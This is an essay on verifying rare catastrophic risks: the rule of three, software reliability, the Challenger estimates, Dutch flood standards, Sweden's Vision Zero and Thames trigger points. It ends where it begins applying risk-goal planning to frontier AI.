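If a system has a chance $p$ of failing each year, the chance of $n$ years without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this limit can make a side effect nobody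 observed look more common than it is.

For catastrophes, the rule demands a great deal of experience:

| Yearly chance of failure to rule out | Failure-free system-years needed | Time needed with 100 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 years |

Because the country with the pesticide has only one food system, it would need 30,000 years of harvests to verify its goal of 1 in 10,000 by counting famines, and people have been farming for only about 12,000 years.

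A safe system can also fail the test. Suppose a system's true risk is 1 in a million a year, a tenth of a goal of 1 in 100,000. It still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300,000 system-years. After one failure, the planners would need about 474,000 system-years in total to support the same claim.

Running many systems side by side saves time only if the danger doesn't depend on each system's age. A hundred test fields sprayed for three years give 300 field-years of data, but they cannot show damage that takes thirty years to appear.

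Littlewood and Strigini express the difficulty in another way. For an observer who starts with no beliefs about a system's reliability, a period $t_0$ without failure gives a chance of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

that the system will survive a further period $t$. Thirty good harvests therefore give only an even chance of thirty more. This is too gloomy for a country whose scientists know something about soil, but it shows how much of any stronger claim has to come from that other knowledge.

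### Why very reliable software is so hard to verify

Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft and regulators wanted some equipment to fail catastrophically less than once per billion flight hours. Fleets fly so many hours that engineers can't dismiss this limit, even though nobody can verify that equipment meets it.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a program that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

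Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. The first was to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Common faults show up early, so the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find.

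The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder, so different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

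This is the same problem as the grain reserve beside the port, and testing is no better at revealing it. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 300.

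Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining proofs, tests and past experience supports a somewhat stronger claim, but not one as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

Faster computers have since made testing easier. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that engineers can now simulate very long operation, but say the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are right. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can verify, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail no more than once in a billion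 demands, compared with once in 10 million for a reactor planned twenty years earlier.

Self-driving cars are a more recent case. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles, and calls it even harder to prove that such cars meet their safety goals than to meet them. If nobody had died in 20 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the death rate at about one per 7 million miles. American drivers have roughly one death per 100 million miles. Deaths alone could not have shown whether the cars were much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous.

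### When the calculation may be wrong

When testing isn't feasible, experts often calculate a risk from theory instead, and the resulting probabilities can be extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk on the dangers of physics experiments.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the chance of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let $r$ be the calculated risk, $q$ the chance that the argument is flawed, and $r'$ the risk if it is. The total risk is then

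$$(1-q)\,r + q\,r'.$$

In their example, the calculated risk in a report is one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. A theory, a model or a calculation can each fail, so the chance that the whole argument is sound is

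$$1 - q = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C),$$

where $T$ means that the theory is adequate, $M$ that the model is adequate and $C$ that the calculation is correct.

This matters for modest goals too. Suppose the country's planners calculate a famine risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, well within their goal. They are 99.9 per cent sure of the theory, 95 per cent sure of the model and 99 per cent sure of the arithmetic, which leaves about a 6 per cent chance of a flaw. If the yearly risk given a flaw is 1 in 100, the total is about 1 in 1,500, more than six times the goal. The planners would do better to check the model than to recalculate the 1 in 20,000 more precisely, which would barely change the total.

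Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument puts a risk close to zero, a flaw in it is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. A second, independent argument reduces this problem. In their example, if each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million, and the total risk would fall to about 2 in a billion. If a tenth of the flaws affected both arguments, the total risk would be about 1 in 10 million. Two teams that use the same data and assumptions therefore add less confidence than they seem to.

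The formula's weak point is the risk if the argument fails, because nobody has a good way to estimate it. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the original example would fall from one in a million to two in a billion. So the formula can show that a report can't justify a figure of one in a billion, but it is much less useful for finding the right figure.

### The *Challenger* estimates

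In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

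*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 earlier flights without a loss put the upper limit on the risk per flight at about 12 per cent, and even if the engineers were right, there was a 79 per cent chance of completing all 24 safely. The clean record was therefore hardly any evidence for the managers' figure. The engineers' figure also fitted the history of other rockets better. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

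The managers also had warning signs. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which were never supposed to erode. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth that would make a seal fail. Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge may still be standing, but its design has failed. The officials also relied on an erosion formula fitted to scattered data, and actual erosion could easily be twice what it predicted.

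NASA had changed what counted as a failure in the main engines. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only blades that broke completely, and by that standard no engine had failed. An independent panel judging a risk goal could be misled in the same way if the ministry it oversees is allowed to redefine what counts as a famine.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risks of the early flights. According to a news report on collectSPACE, the recalculated chance of disaster was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If those figures are right, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, as it did. Either it was very lucky or the new figures are somewhat too high, but it is hard to see how the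 risk could have been anywhere near 1 in 100,000.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recounts that engineers at the company that supplied the space shuttle Challenger's seals warned of a catastrophe six months before the launch. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but NASA officials objected and the company's managers overruled them. Better science would not have been enough to save the crew, because the engineers had already recognised the hazard and the people in charge expected them to prove that the shuttle would fail. Price argues that when a mistake would be disastrous, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to dismiss the warning.

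### Reasoning about what is possible

Jablonowski regards statistical techniques as irrelevant to high-stakes risks, and perhaps planners should stop using small probabilities if nobody can verify them. But his fuzzy criteria still require planners to place each option somewhere on a scale of risk.

Derbyshire would replace the probability scale with one drawn from potential surprise theory, which the economist G. L. S. Shackle developed in the mid-twentieth century. Planners ask how surprised they would be if an outcome happened, given how they see the world today. An outcome scores zero if nothing seems to prevent it and, say, 10 if it would completely astonish them.

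The main advantage of degrees of surprise is that planners don't need a complete list of outcomes. Probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so planners who use them have to reserve some for causes nobody has thought of. Derbyshire cites evidence that people reserve too little, because they give a broad category like "other causes" a lower probability than the combined total they would give its members if they judged each one separately. The planners who reserved a fifth of their risk budget for unlisted causes may well have made this mistake. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so planners can add a newly discovered danger without lowering the scores of others.

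In Shackle's theory, people choose between options by comparing the most striking good and bad outcomes of each, taking into account both how much is at stake and how surprising the outcome would be. For the country with the pesticide, the bad outcomes might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Option | Most striking bad outcome | Surprise, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the pesticide now | Pests destroy the harvest | 1 |
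| Keep spraying | The soil fails | 3 |
| Grow several resistant varieties | A new disease destroys all of them | 8 |

Strict minimax ranks the three options equally because each could end in famine. Planners who consider how surprising each outcome would be would prefer the resistant varieties, unless another option had a much better upside.

But surprise can't express how risks accumulate. In Shackle's theory, the surprise at "A or B" is that of whichever outcome is less surprising:

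$$s(A \text{ or } B) = \min\{s(A),\, s(B)\}.$$

If ten possible causes of famine each score 8 for surprise, a famine from any of them also scores 8, just as if there were only one. A danger that scores 8 every year also scores 8 over a century. Planners therefore can't use surprise to divide a risk budget or to notice that a small yearly risk becomes large over time. The scale also doesn't correct overconfidence. Derbyshire accepts that it is entirely subjective, and NASA's managers would presumably have given the loss of a shuttle a score close to 10.

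His main example is the British government's response to COVID-19. He blames the decision to model the epidemic first for a two-week delay in imposing a strict quarantine, and cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. He has a point that officials trusted early figures for how fast the virus spread when they had little reason to. But someone using probabilities could have allowed for much faster spread and reached the same conclusion, so the example is a better argument against false precision than against using probabilities.

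Thinking in possibilities could also rule out too many actions, since people can imagine a disaster for almost any of them. Price raises this objection to his own principle that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can ignore it. He replies that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. Derbyshire similarly warns that policymakers will stop listening if analysts treat too many outcomes as possible.

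Both answers are sensible, but like Jablonowski's thresholds, they reintroduce a rough judgement of likelihood. It seems best to use possibility to list hazards and decide what to investigate, and rough probabilities, perhaps correct only to the nearest factor of ten, to add risks together.

### Planning when nobody can verify the goal

In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini give three choices to engineers who can't verify a requirement. They can use the system with limited confidence, not use it, or set a less strict requirement at first and treat this openly as a political decision about acceptable risk. Planners working backwards can also change the plan so that less depends on what nobody can verify.

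British guidelines for nuclear power did this for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini's first article, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that failure rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which a simulation may be able to provide. Separate safeguards had to supply the rest of the protection, but engineers had to show that these wouldn't fail together with the software.

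The country with the pesticide could reduce the stakes by allowing spraying only in a region whose whole harvest its grain stores could replace. If the soil there failed, people would lose farmland but nobody would starve. The planners would no longer need to prove that the chance of soil failure is only 1 in 10,000, and they would learn about the pesticide from its effects in that region.

They might then expand spraying as evidence builds. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping. Companies start with a limited deployment and expand as safe operation supports stronger predictions. The method relies on some evidence about the software from before deployment. For an observer with no prior beliefs, a system that has run for 1,000 years without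 a failure has only a 1 in 300 chance of reaching 300,000 years without one, however many stages the company uses. Expanding in stages limits the damage from early failures but doesn't prevent them, so it suits only failures that people can survive.

Reversible steps help most when planners set a rule in advance for when to turn back. The rule has to respond to early warnings, because by the time a catastrophe happens it is too late. For example, the government could stop expanding if the soil lost one point more than expected in a decade, even if harvests were excellent. It should also make the rule hard to loosen, because people easily redefine a warning as normal once they have survived it a few times, as happened at NASA.

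Safety margins protect against some errors that nobody has found. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than they think. This works because more steel makes the bridge stronger in a predictable way. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, so programmers can't simply make a program three times as strong.

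Food systems are more like bridges in this respect. Lowering the calculated risk of famine from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 protects nobody if the calculation is wrong, while an extra year of stored grain will feed people whatever ruined the harvest. Stored grain can't replace permanently lost soil, so the soil needs its own safety margin.

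## Public programmes that planned backwards from a risk goal, and their results

Jablonowski thinks planning from a risk goal can succeed only on a wide scale, but size alone is not enough. Some institution also has to:

- set the goal, with the authority to bind the people who must act on it
- set interim targets, so that a delay shows up decades before the final date
- pay for measures that bring benefits long after the next election
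- monitor progress, preferably through people who don't do the work themselves
- follow a rule for revising the plan, which covers who may change the goal and when

The Netherlands has tried to do all this for floods and Sweden for road accidents. Both countries started before Jablonowski wrote about backcasting.

### Dutch flood protection

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dykes of the south-western Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The government appointed a Delta Committee, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dykes ought to be. He looked for the height at which building costs and expected flood losses together are lowest. In simplified form, the cost of adding $X$ metres is

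$$C(X) = kX + \frac{p_0\, e^{-\alpha X}\, V}{\delta},$$

where $k$ is the building cost per metre, $p_0$ the present yearly chance of a flood, $V$ the loss if one happens and $\delta$ the discount rate. The number $\alpha$ describes how quickly extra height makes floods rarer. The total is lowest when the yearly chance of a flood is

$$p^* = \frac{\delta k}{\alpha V}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that each metre of dyke height costs 50 million, a flood would destroy 10 billion, the discount rate is 2 per cent, and every extra 0.9 metres makes floods ten times rarer. The best yearly chance of a flood is then about 1 in 26,000. If the wealth behind the dyke doubles, the best chance falls to 1 in 52,000, so a standard derived this way goes out of date as a country grows richer.

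For the densely populated west, van Dantzig's method gave a flood probability of roughly 1 in 125,000 a year. The committee recommended dykes there that could withstand a water level the sea would exceed once in 10,000 years, and assumed that a sound dyke would survive a somewhat higher level. Engineers then worked back from the water level to the height of each dyke. The goal came from cost-benefit analysis and set no separate limit on the risk to any one person.

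The standards in force since 2017 add such a limit. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch infrastructure minister, gives it as a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, allowing for people who get away in time. If a share $e$ of the population escapes and a share $m$ of those who remain would die, the yearly chance $p$ that a dyke section fails has to satisfy

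$$p \le \frac{1/100{,}000}{(1-e)\,m}.$$

In a deep polder near the coast, perhaps only 10 per cent of people could leave before a storm and 5 per cent of those who stayed would drown, so the dyke may fail at most once in 4,500 years. Along a river that gives several days' warning, 80 per cent might leave and 1 per cent of the rest might die, so the dyke may fail up to once in 200 years. (These shares are invented.) The government set a stricter standard where a flood could kill many people at once, cause great economic damage or disable infrastructure of national importance. It also allowed for expected growth in population and wealth up to 2050, which is why all the primary defences, those along the sea, big lakes and big rivers, have to meet their standards by 1 January 2050.

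The law requires a review of the standards every 12 years. The first review found no reason to change most of them, but the minister now plans to relax several:

| Dyke sections | Present standard, chance per year | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Two on the river Waal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| One on the Hollandsche IJssel | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two on the island of Schiermonnikoog | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
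| One on the island of Terschelling | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 100 |

The original planners were pessimistic about how many people on the islands could reach safety, and newer simulations also show fewer deaths in some areas. If the individual limit alone determines Schiermonnikoog's standard, the change means that a flood there would kill about 1 person in 1,000, rather than the 1 in 100 planners had assumed. A storm barrier on the Hollandsche IJssel now closes more reliably, so the dykes behind it can be weaker for the same total risk.

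The limit of 1 in 100,000 has stayed the same, and the planners changed the technical targets because they had learned something about floods. Revision ought to work this way. But the minister also writes that rising costs make well-fitted standards more important. A government short of money has more reason to look for standards that are too strict than for ones that are too lax. Regional leaders in the north asked for a separate standard for the islands, but the minister refused because money spent on unnecessarily strong dykes in one place cannot be spent where people urgently need it.

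### The pace and cost of the dykes

By January 2026, after ten years of joint work by the state and the regional water authorities, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres of dyke that need strengthening met the standard. The other 1,170 kilometres must meet it within 24 years, which requires strengthening about 49 kilometres a year, compared with an average of 23 so far. The ministry acknowledges in written answers to parliament, *Antwoord op de vragen over het jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*, that projects cost more and take longer than when the programme began in 2014. It will decide in 2030 whether to ask for extra money. If the pace hasn't changed by then, the builders will have to strengthen about 54 kilometres a year.

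Results look better when measured by the share of people with the basic protection. That share was 80 per cent in 2020, and the Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting*, the 2026 annual report of the national water programme, puts it at 82 per cent. The newer figure may be a forecast rather than a current count, because Deltaprogramma's *Naar een nieuwe balans in de leefomgeving*, from the year before, expected 82 per cent only in 2029. The two measures are compatible because a dyke can give everyone behind it the basic protection and still fall short of a stricter standard that the government set to prevent economic damage.

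The Delta Programme expects its measures for 2015 to 2050 to cost about 38 billion euros, give or take 4 billion, against a budget of about 29 billion. Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro* reports a wider gap, with 40 billion needed and 28 billion available. The country therefore lacks the money to reach its legal goal. The law does at least make this shortfall visible, because members of parliament could ask whether rising costs endangered the 2050 deadline, and the ministry had to reply that the duty still stands.

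Flood defences also have to be maintained. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* reports that two of the country's six storm surge barriers failed their legal requirements in 2025, partly because maintenance had fallen behind. The barrier near Rotterdam must not fail to close more than once in 100 times, and the software that closes it needs replacing. The government has cancelled many new construction projects to pay for maintenance. Measuring progress only in kilometres of new dyke would not have revealed this loss of protection.

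Some floods fall outside the goal. *Backcasting for Transformative Water Management* (van der Voorn, 2023) reports that heavy rain in July 2021 caused an estimated 350 to 600 million euros of damage in the province of Limburg, much of it in the valley of a small tributary of the Meuse. The minister distinguishes flood safety, which concerns deaths and very large damage, from "nuisance" flooding, which can be costly but rarely kills. Other authorities deal with most nuisance flooding. The programme also has goals for 2050 on water shortages and resilience to extreme weather, but neither has a numerical limit like the one for flood deaths. The programme estimates progress on each at about 10 per cent, with a large margin of uncertainty.

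The Netherlands has had no comparable sea flood since 1953. By the rule of three, 73 years without such a flood rules out only a yearly chance above about 1 in 24. The claim that the country is much safer than that rests on engineers' calculations of how dykes fail.

### Sweden's Vision Zero

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Road deaths are frequent enough that counting them can show progress towards this goal. The policy also shifted much of the responsibility for safety from drivers to the people who design roads and vehicles. Drivers will always make mistakes, so designers must prevent those mistakes from being fatal.

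The designers can start with what the human body survives and work back to a speed. Claes Tingvall, one of the main architects of the policy, and the Australian researcher Narelle Haworth set out the result in 1999:

| What can happen on the road | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car hits another car from the side | 50 km/h |
| Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
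| None of these, because of barriers and separate crossings | 100 km/h or more |

The limits are low because the energy in a crash rises with the square of speed. A car at 50 km/h has 2.8 times the energy of one at 30 km/h. The limit for head-on collisions is higher because belts, airbags and the front of the car absorb much of the energy, whereas pedestrians have no such protection and car doors are thin.

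Authorities can put a barrier down the middle of a road where people want to drive at 100 km/h but the limit is 70. Sweden did this on many rural roads from the late 1990s, usually with a steel cable and an overtaking lane that alternates between the two directions. Follow-up studies by the Swedish road research institute VTI found that deaths on these roads fell by roughly three-quarters. Some of that drop may be chance, since officials tend to rebuild roads after unusually bad years.

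The derived speeds are less exact than the table suggests. Early studies put the chance that a pedestrian dies when hit at 50 km/h far too high, because minor accidents often went unrecorded. Using German data corrected for this, Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander estimated in 2009 that about 8 per cent die at 50 km/h and 1.5 per cent at 30. The risk at 50 is still more than five times the risk at 30, which supports the lower speed, but no speed that people would find useful is completely safe.

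Since zero is so far away, interim targets have had to guide most of the practical work:

| Target | Starting level | Deaths allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve deaths by 2007 | 537 (1996) | About 270 | 471 |
| Halve deaths by 2020 | About 440 (average for 2006–2008) | 220 | 204 |
| Halve deaths by 2030 | 266 (average for 2017–2019) | 133 | 203 in 2025 |

The country missed the first target by a wide margin. It met the second in a pandemic year, though deaths stayed below 220 in 2021 too. A change in counting also helped a little, because officials have systematically excluded suicides only since 2010, after the baseline period.

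Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997 and 203 in 2025, which Trafikanalys' official statistics, *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), describe as the lowest figure since the Second World War. Deaths per 100,000 people have fallen by 71 per cent since 2000, to 1.9. Reaching the third target would require cutting deaths by about 8 per cent a year until 2030, but they have fallen by an average of only a little over 3 per cent a year since 1997. At that rate, about 170 people would die in 2030. Trafikanalys' *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026) also judges recent progress too slow.

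### How much of the fall came from the policy

Road deaths in Sweden were already falling before Vision Zero, from about 1,300 in 1970 to 537 in 1996, also a little over 3 per cent a year. Extending this trend in 1997 would have given a forecast close to the actual number of deaths in 2025.

Road deaths also fell across the 27 current members of the European Union, from about 51,400 in 2001 to 19,400 in 2025 (the preliminary figure in the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*). They fell by 62 per cent, compared with 65 per cent in Sweden. All these countries benefited from airbags, electronic stability control and better emergency care, and people drove less during the recession after 2008.

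These comparisons don't show that the policy failed. Sweden began with one of the lowest death rates in the world, so it had probably already made many of the easy improvements, such as seat-belt laws. Its rate is still less than half the EU average. Other governments also copied parts of Vision Zero, so their countries are a poor control group. Safer cars are also partly connected to the policy, because Tingvall chaired Euro NCAP, the programme that publishes crash-test ratings, in its early years.

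Studies of single measures give clearer evidence. Anna Vadeby and Åsa Forsman of VTI studied the speed limits Sweden introduced from 2008. On rural roads where the limit fell from 90 to 80 km/h, they found 14 fewer deaths a year but no clear change in serious injuries. Fourteen deaths is about 4 per cent of the total fall in annual deaths since 1997. Adding up the effects of many such measures could in principle give an estimate for the whole policy, but some of the measures would have happened without it.

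The pattern of deaths also fits the derivation fairly well. According to Trafikanalys, fatal accidents in 2025 were most common on roads with limits of 70 and 80 km/h and rare on the fastest roads, where barriers usually separate the traffic. *Bilaga 5 Resultatkonferens*, from the Swedish transport agency Trafikverket, attributes the long decline in deaths among car occupants to better roads and safer cars. Central barriers do not protect cyclists who fall, and Trafikverket's *Minnesanteckningar GNS möte nr 2 maj 2026* (2026) reports that cyclist deaths have not changed in fifteen years and that cyclists now make up more than half of the seriously injured.

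Vision Zero seems to have given Sweden a good way to find safety measures, several of which clearly saved lives. The data are consistent with either a large or a small effect, so it is unknown how many more people would have died without the goal.

### What happens after a backcasting project

Most backcasting projects are much smaller than these programmes. They often end with a report and a few workshops, and few researchers have studied what happened afterwards.

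The Dutch researcher Jaco Quist studied the effects of three backcasting projects from the 1990s. One looked for protein foods that could replace meat, another for ways to combine farming, nature and water storage on the same land, and the third for more sustainable ways for households to shop, cook and eat. Five to ten years later, he interviewed participants and traced research programmes, business activities and policies back to the projects. The first two had led to substantial further work, but the household project had led to very little. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt concluded in 2011 that participatory backcasting can have lasting effects, but not automatically. Projects did better when people in influential positions adopted the vision and kept promoting it.

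This is weak evidence that backcasting reduces harm. Three projects from one country can't show which conditions matter most, and Quist had no similar projects without backcasting to compare them with. People who already cared about meat substitutes might have founded the same companies anyway. Quist also measured activity, such as new research, rather than whether diets or land use changed on a large scale. Participants who helped start a project may also remember it as more important than it was.

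Van der Voorn's thesis extends the comparison to ten climate-adaptation cases on three continents. It also combines backcasting with adaptive management, in which people adjust measures as they learn how a river or coast responds, and applies this method to a case in South Africa. Ten cases allow more useful comparisons between ways of organising a project, but if all of them used backcasting, they provide no evidence of what would have happened without it. Van der Voorn also notes that researchers often do not know how much adaptation measures reduce climate risk, or for whom.

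Companies add little evidence. Thorén and Vendel (2018), in *Backcasting as a strategic management tool for meeting VUCA challenges*, argue from existing literature that backcasting could help managers deal with uncertainty, but they find that businesses have made limited use of it. The Montreal Protocol is probably a more persuasive success than any of these projects, but its negotiators did not begin with a full backcast.

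### Trigger points and the Thames

The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, set out its plan for the Thames estuary in Thames Estuary 2100, published in 2012. The estuary's defences, including the Thames Barrier, protect about 1.4 million people. The sea may rise by half a metre or by two metres by 2100, so the agency planned for a range of rises rather than a single forecast. It worked out several sequences of measures, from raising existing walls to building a new barrier further downstream, and estimated how much sea-level rise each could handle.

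It then set trigger points, conditions under which people have to start preparing the next measure. The trigger has to come before the old defences stop being adequate, because the new ones take decades to plan and build. If the defences are adequate up to a rise of $X^*$, the sea rises by $g$ per year and the next measure has a lead time of $\ell$ years, the trigger is

$$X_{\text{trigger}} = X^* - g\,\ell.$$

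Suppose a barrier is safe until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, and a replacement takes 30 years (all figures are invented). Planning has to begin when the sea has risen 36 centimetres. If the rise then speeds up to 12 millimetres a year, the sea will pass 60 centimetres after 20 years, and the replacement will come ten years late. Planners should therefore use the fastest rise they consider plausible during the lead time. If that is 12 millimetres a year, planning has to begin at 24 centimetres.

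Starting early gives up some of the benefit of waiting. If the sea keeps rising slowly, planners who start at 24 centimetres will have begun 15 years earlier than necessary. They can limit the cost by taking cheap steps first, such as choosing a site and keeping it free of buildings, and committing to construction later.

The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the Thames Barrier closes. The barrier needs time for maintenance, so engineers want no more than about 50 closures a year. In the winter of 2013–14 it closed 50 times, but 41 of those closures were to make room for heavy river flow. Anyone looking only at the total might have wrongly concluded that the sea had reached the trigger.

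A full review every ten years can change the dates. In 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also wants a decision on the barrier's long-term replacement by 2040, which allows about 30 years to have the new defences ready by 2070.

Dutch law includes a simpler trigger, called a signal value, which for most dyke sections is about three times as strict as their standard. A section that may fail at most once in 1,000 years usually has a signal value of 1 in 3,000. When it becomes weaker than that, its managers have to report to the minister and start planning. If sinking land and higher water double the section's chance of failure every 20 years, they have about 32 years before it falls below its standard, or about 16 if the chance doubles every ten years.

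The whole Dutch programme is also reviewed every six years. The latest review, published in September 2026, keeps the 2050 flood goal but proposes much more work. According to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026), the government's water commissioner, Co Verdaas, wants spending on all water management to rise from about 1 per cent of national income to at least 2 per cent. He also wants preparations to start now for replacing the barrier near Rotterdam, although Deltaprogramma's *Van maakbaar naar weerbaar* (2026) projects that the storm barriers will not reach the end of their lives until the second half of the century. Meanwhile, the programme would reserve land along all large bodies of water for future dykes.

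### Do fixed plans entrench mistakes?

Critics of long-range planning argue that a government that commits to a goal for 2050 will keep building what seemed right in 2020. The Dutch programme provides some evidence for this. Contractors had just strengthened the dykes on the islands of Ameland and Vlieland when the minister decided that the standards for those dykes were stricter than necessary. He notes that the stronger dykes will last longer, so the money isn't completely wasted, but part of it could have gone to sections that needed it sooner.

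Building protection that attracts people into danger would be a larger mistake. Van der Voorn warns that families may move behind a sea wall because they think it makes the area safe, so more people will suffer if water comes over it. In van Dantzig's formula, every new house raises $V$ and therefore the required dyke height, and a higher dyke may then attract more houses. This is lock-in again, caused by the safety measure itself. Doorn, in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, sees a general bias towards short-term safety, and asks what people owe to later generations who will have to live with large protective works.

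According to Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025), a summary of a parliamentary hearing, the Environment Agency, unlike the Dutch, opposes binding national flood targets, arguing that a single target can't capture different types of flood and is difficult to calibrate. The Limburg flood illustrates this concern. But the agency also expected to protect about 40 per cent fewer properties by 2027 than it had planned, mainly because of inflation. Without a legal target, it is easier to accept such a shortfall as the new plan.

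Trigger points and regular reviews answer much of the objection, because they let planners change the measures while keeping the goal. On the Thames, the agency could move a deadline by 15 years without starting again. Verdaas can say that pumps and dykes won't be enough, and that farmers in the most vulnerable areas may have to change their crops, without changing the limit on flood deaths. But planners have to keep some measures open, because they can't widen a river in 2050 if people have built houses on its banks.

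A rule for revising plans also gives planners a respectable way to abandon them. Three Dutch provinces recently replaced a single 2030 deadline for regional dykes, which protect against flooding from canals and smaller rivers, with separate dates for each area. In Blik op Nieuws' *Aanpak voor veilige waterkeringen in een veranderend klimaat*, a provincial official argues that meeting a deadline is no measure of safety. He is right that a careful repair in a dangerous place achieves more than a rushed one in a safe place, and the water authorities will check every regional dyke at least once by 2036. But they would probably have missed the 2030 deadline anyway, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new dates reflect lessons learned or work that fell behind.

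One way to judge a delay is to calculate the risk it adds. Suppose a dyke section has a 1 in 300 chance of failing each year, and the target is 1 in 3,000. Postponing the deadline by ten years adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of a flood in that time. If a ministry had to publish this figure whenever it postponed a deadline, parliament could decide whether the reason for the delay was good enough.

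## Working backwards from tolerable risk in frontier AI

Dutch engineers can start with a limit on a person's yearly chance of dying in a flood, such as 1 in 100,000, and work back to how strong a dyke must be. No government has set a comparable limit for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies that build these models base their plans mostly on what the models can do, and much less on how much harm people would tolerate.

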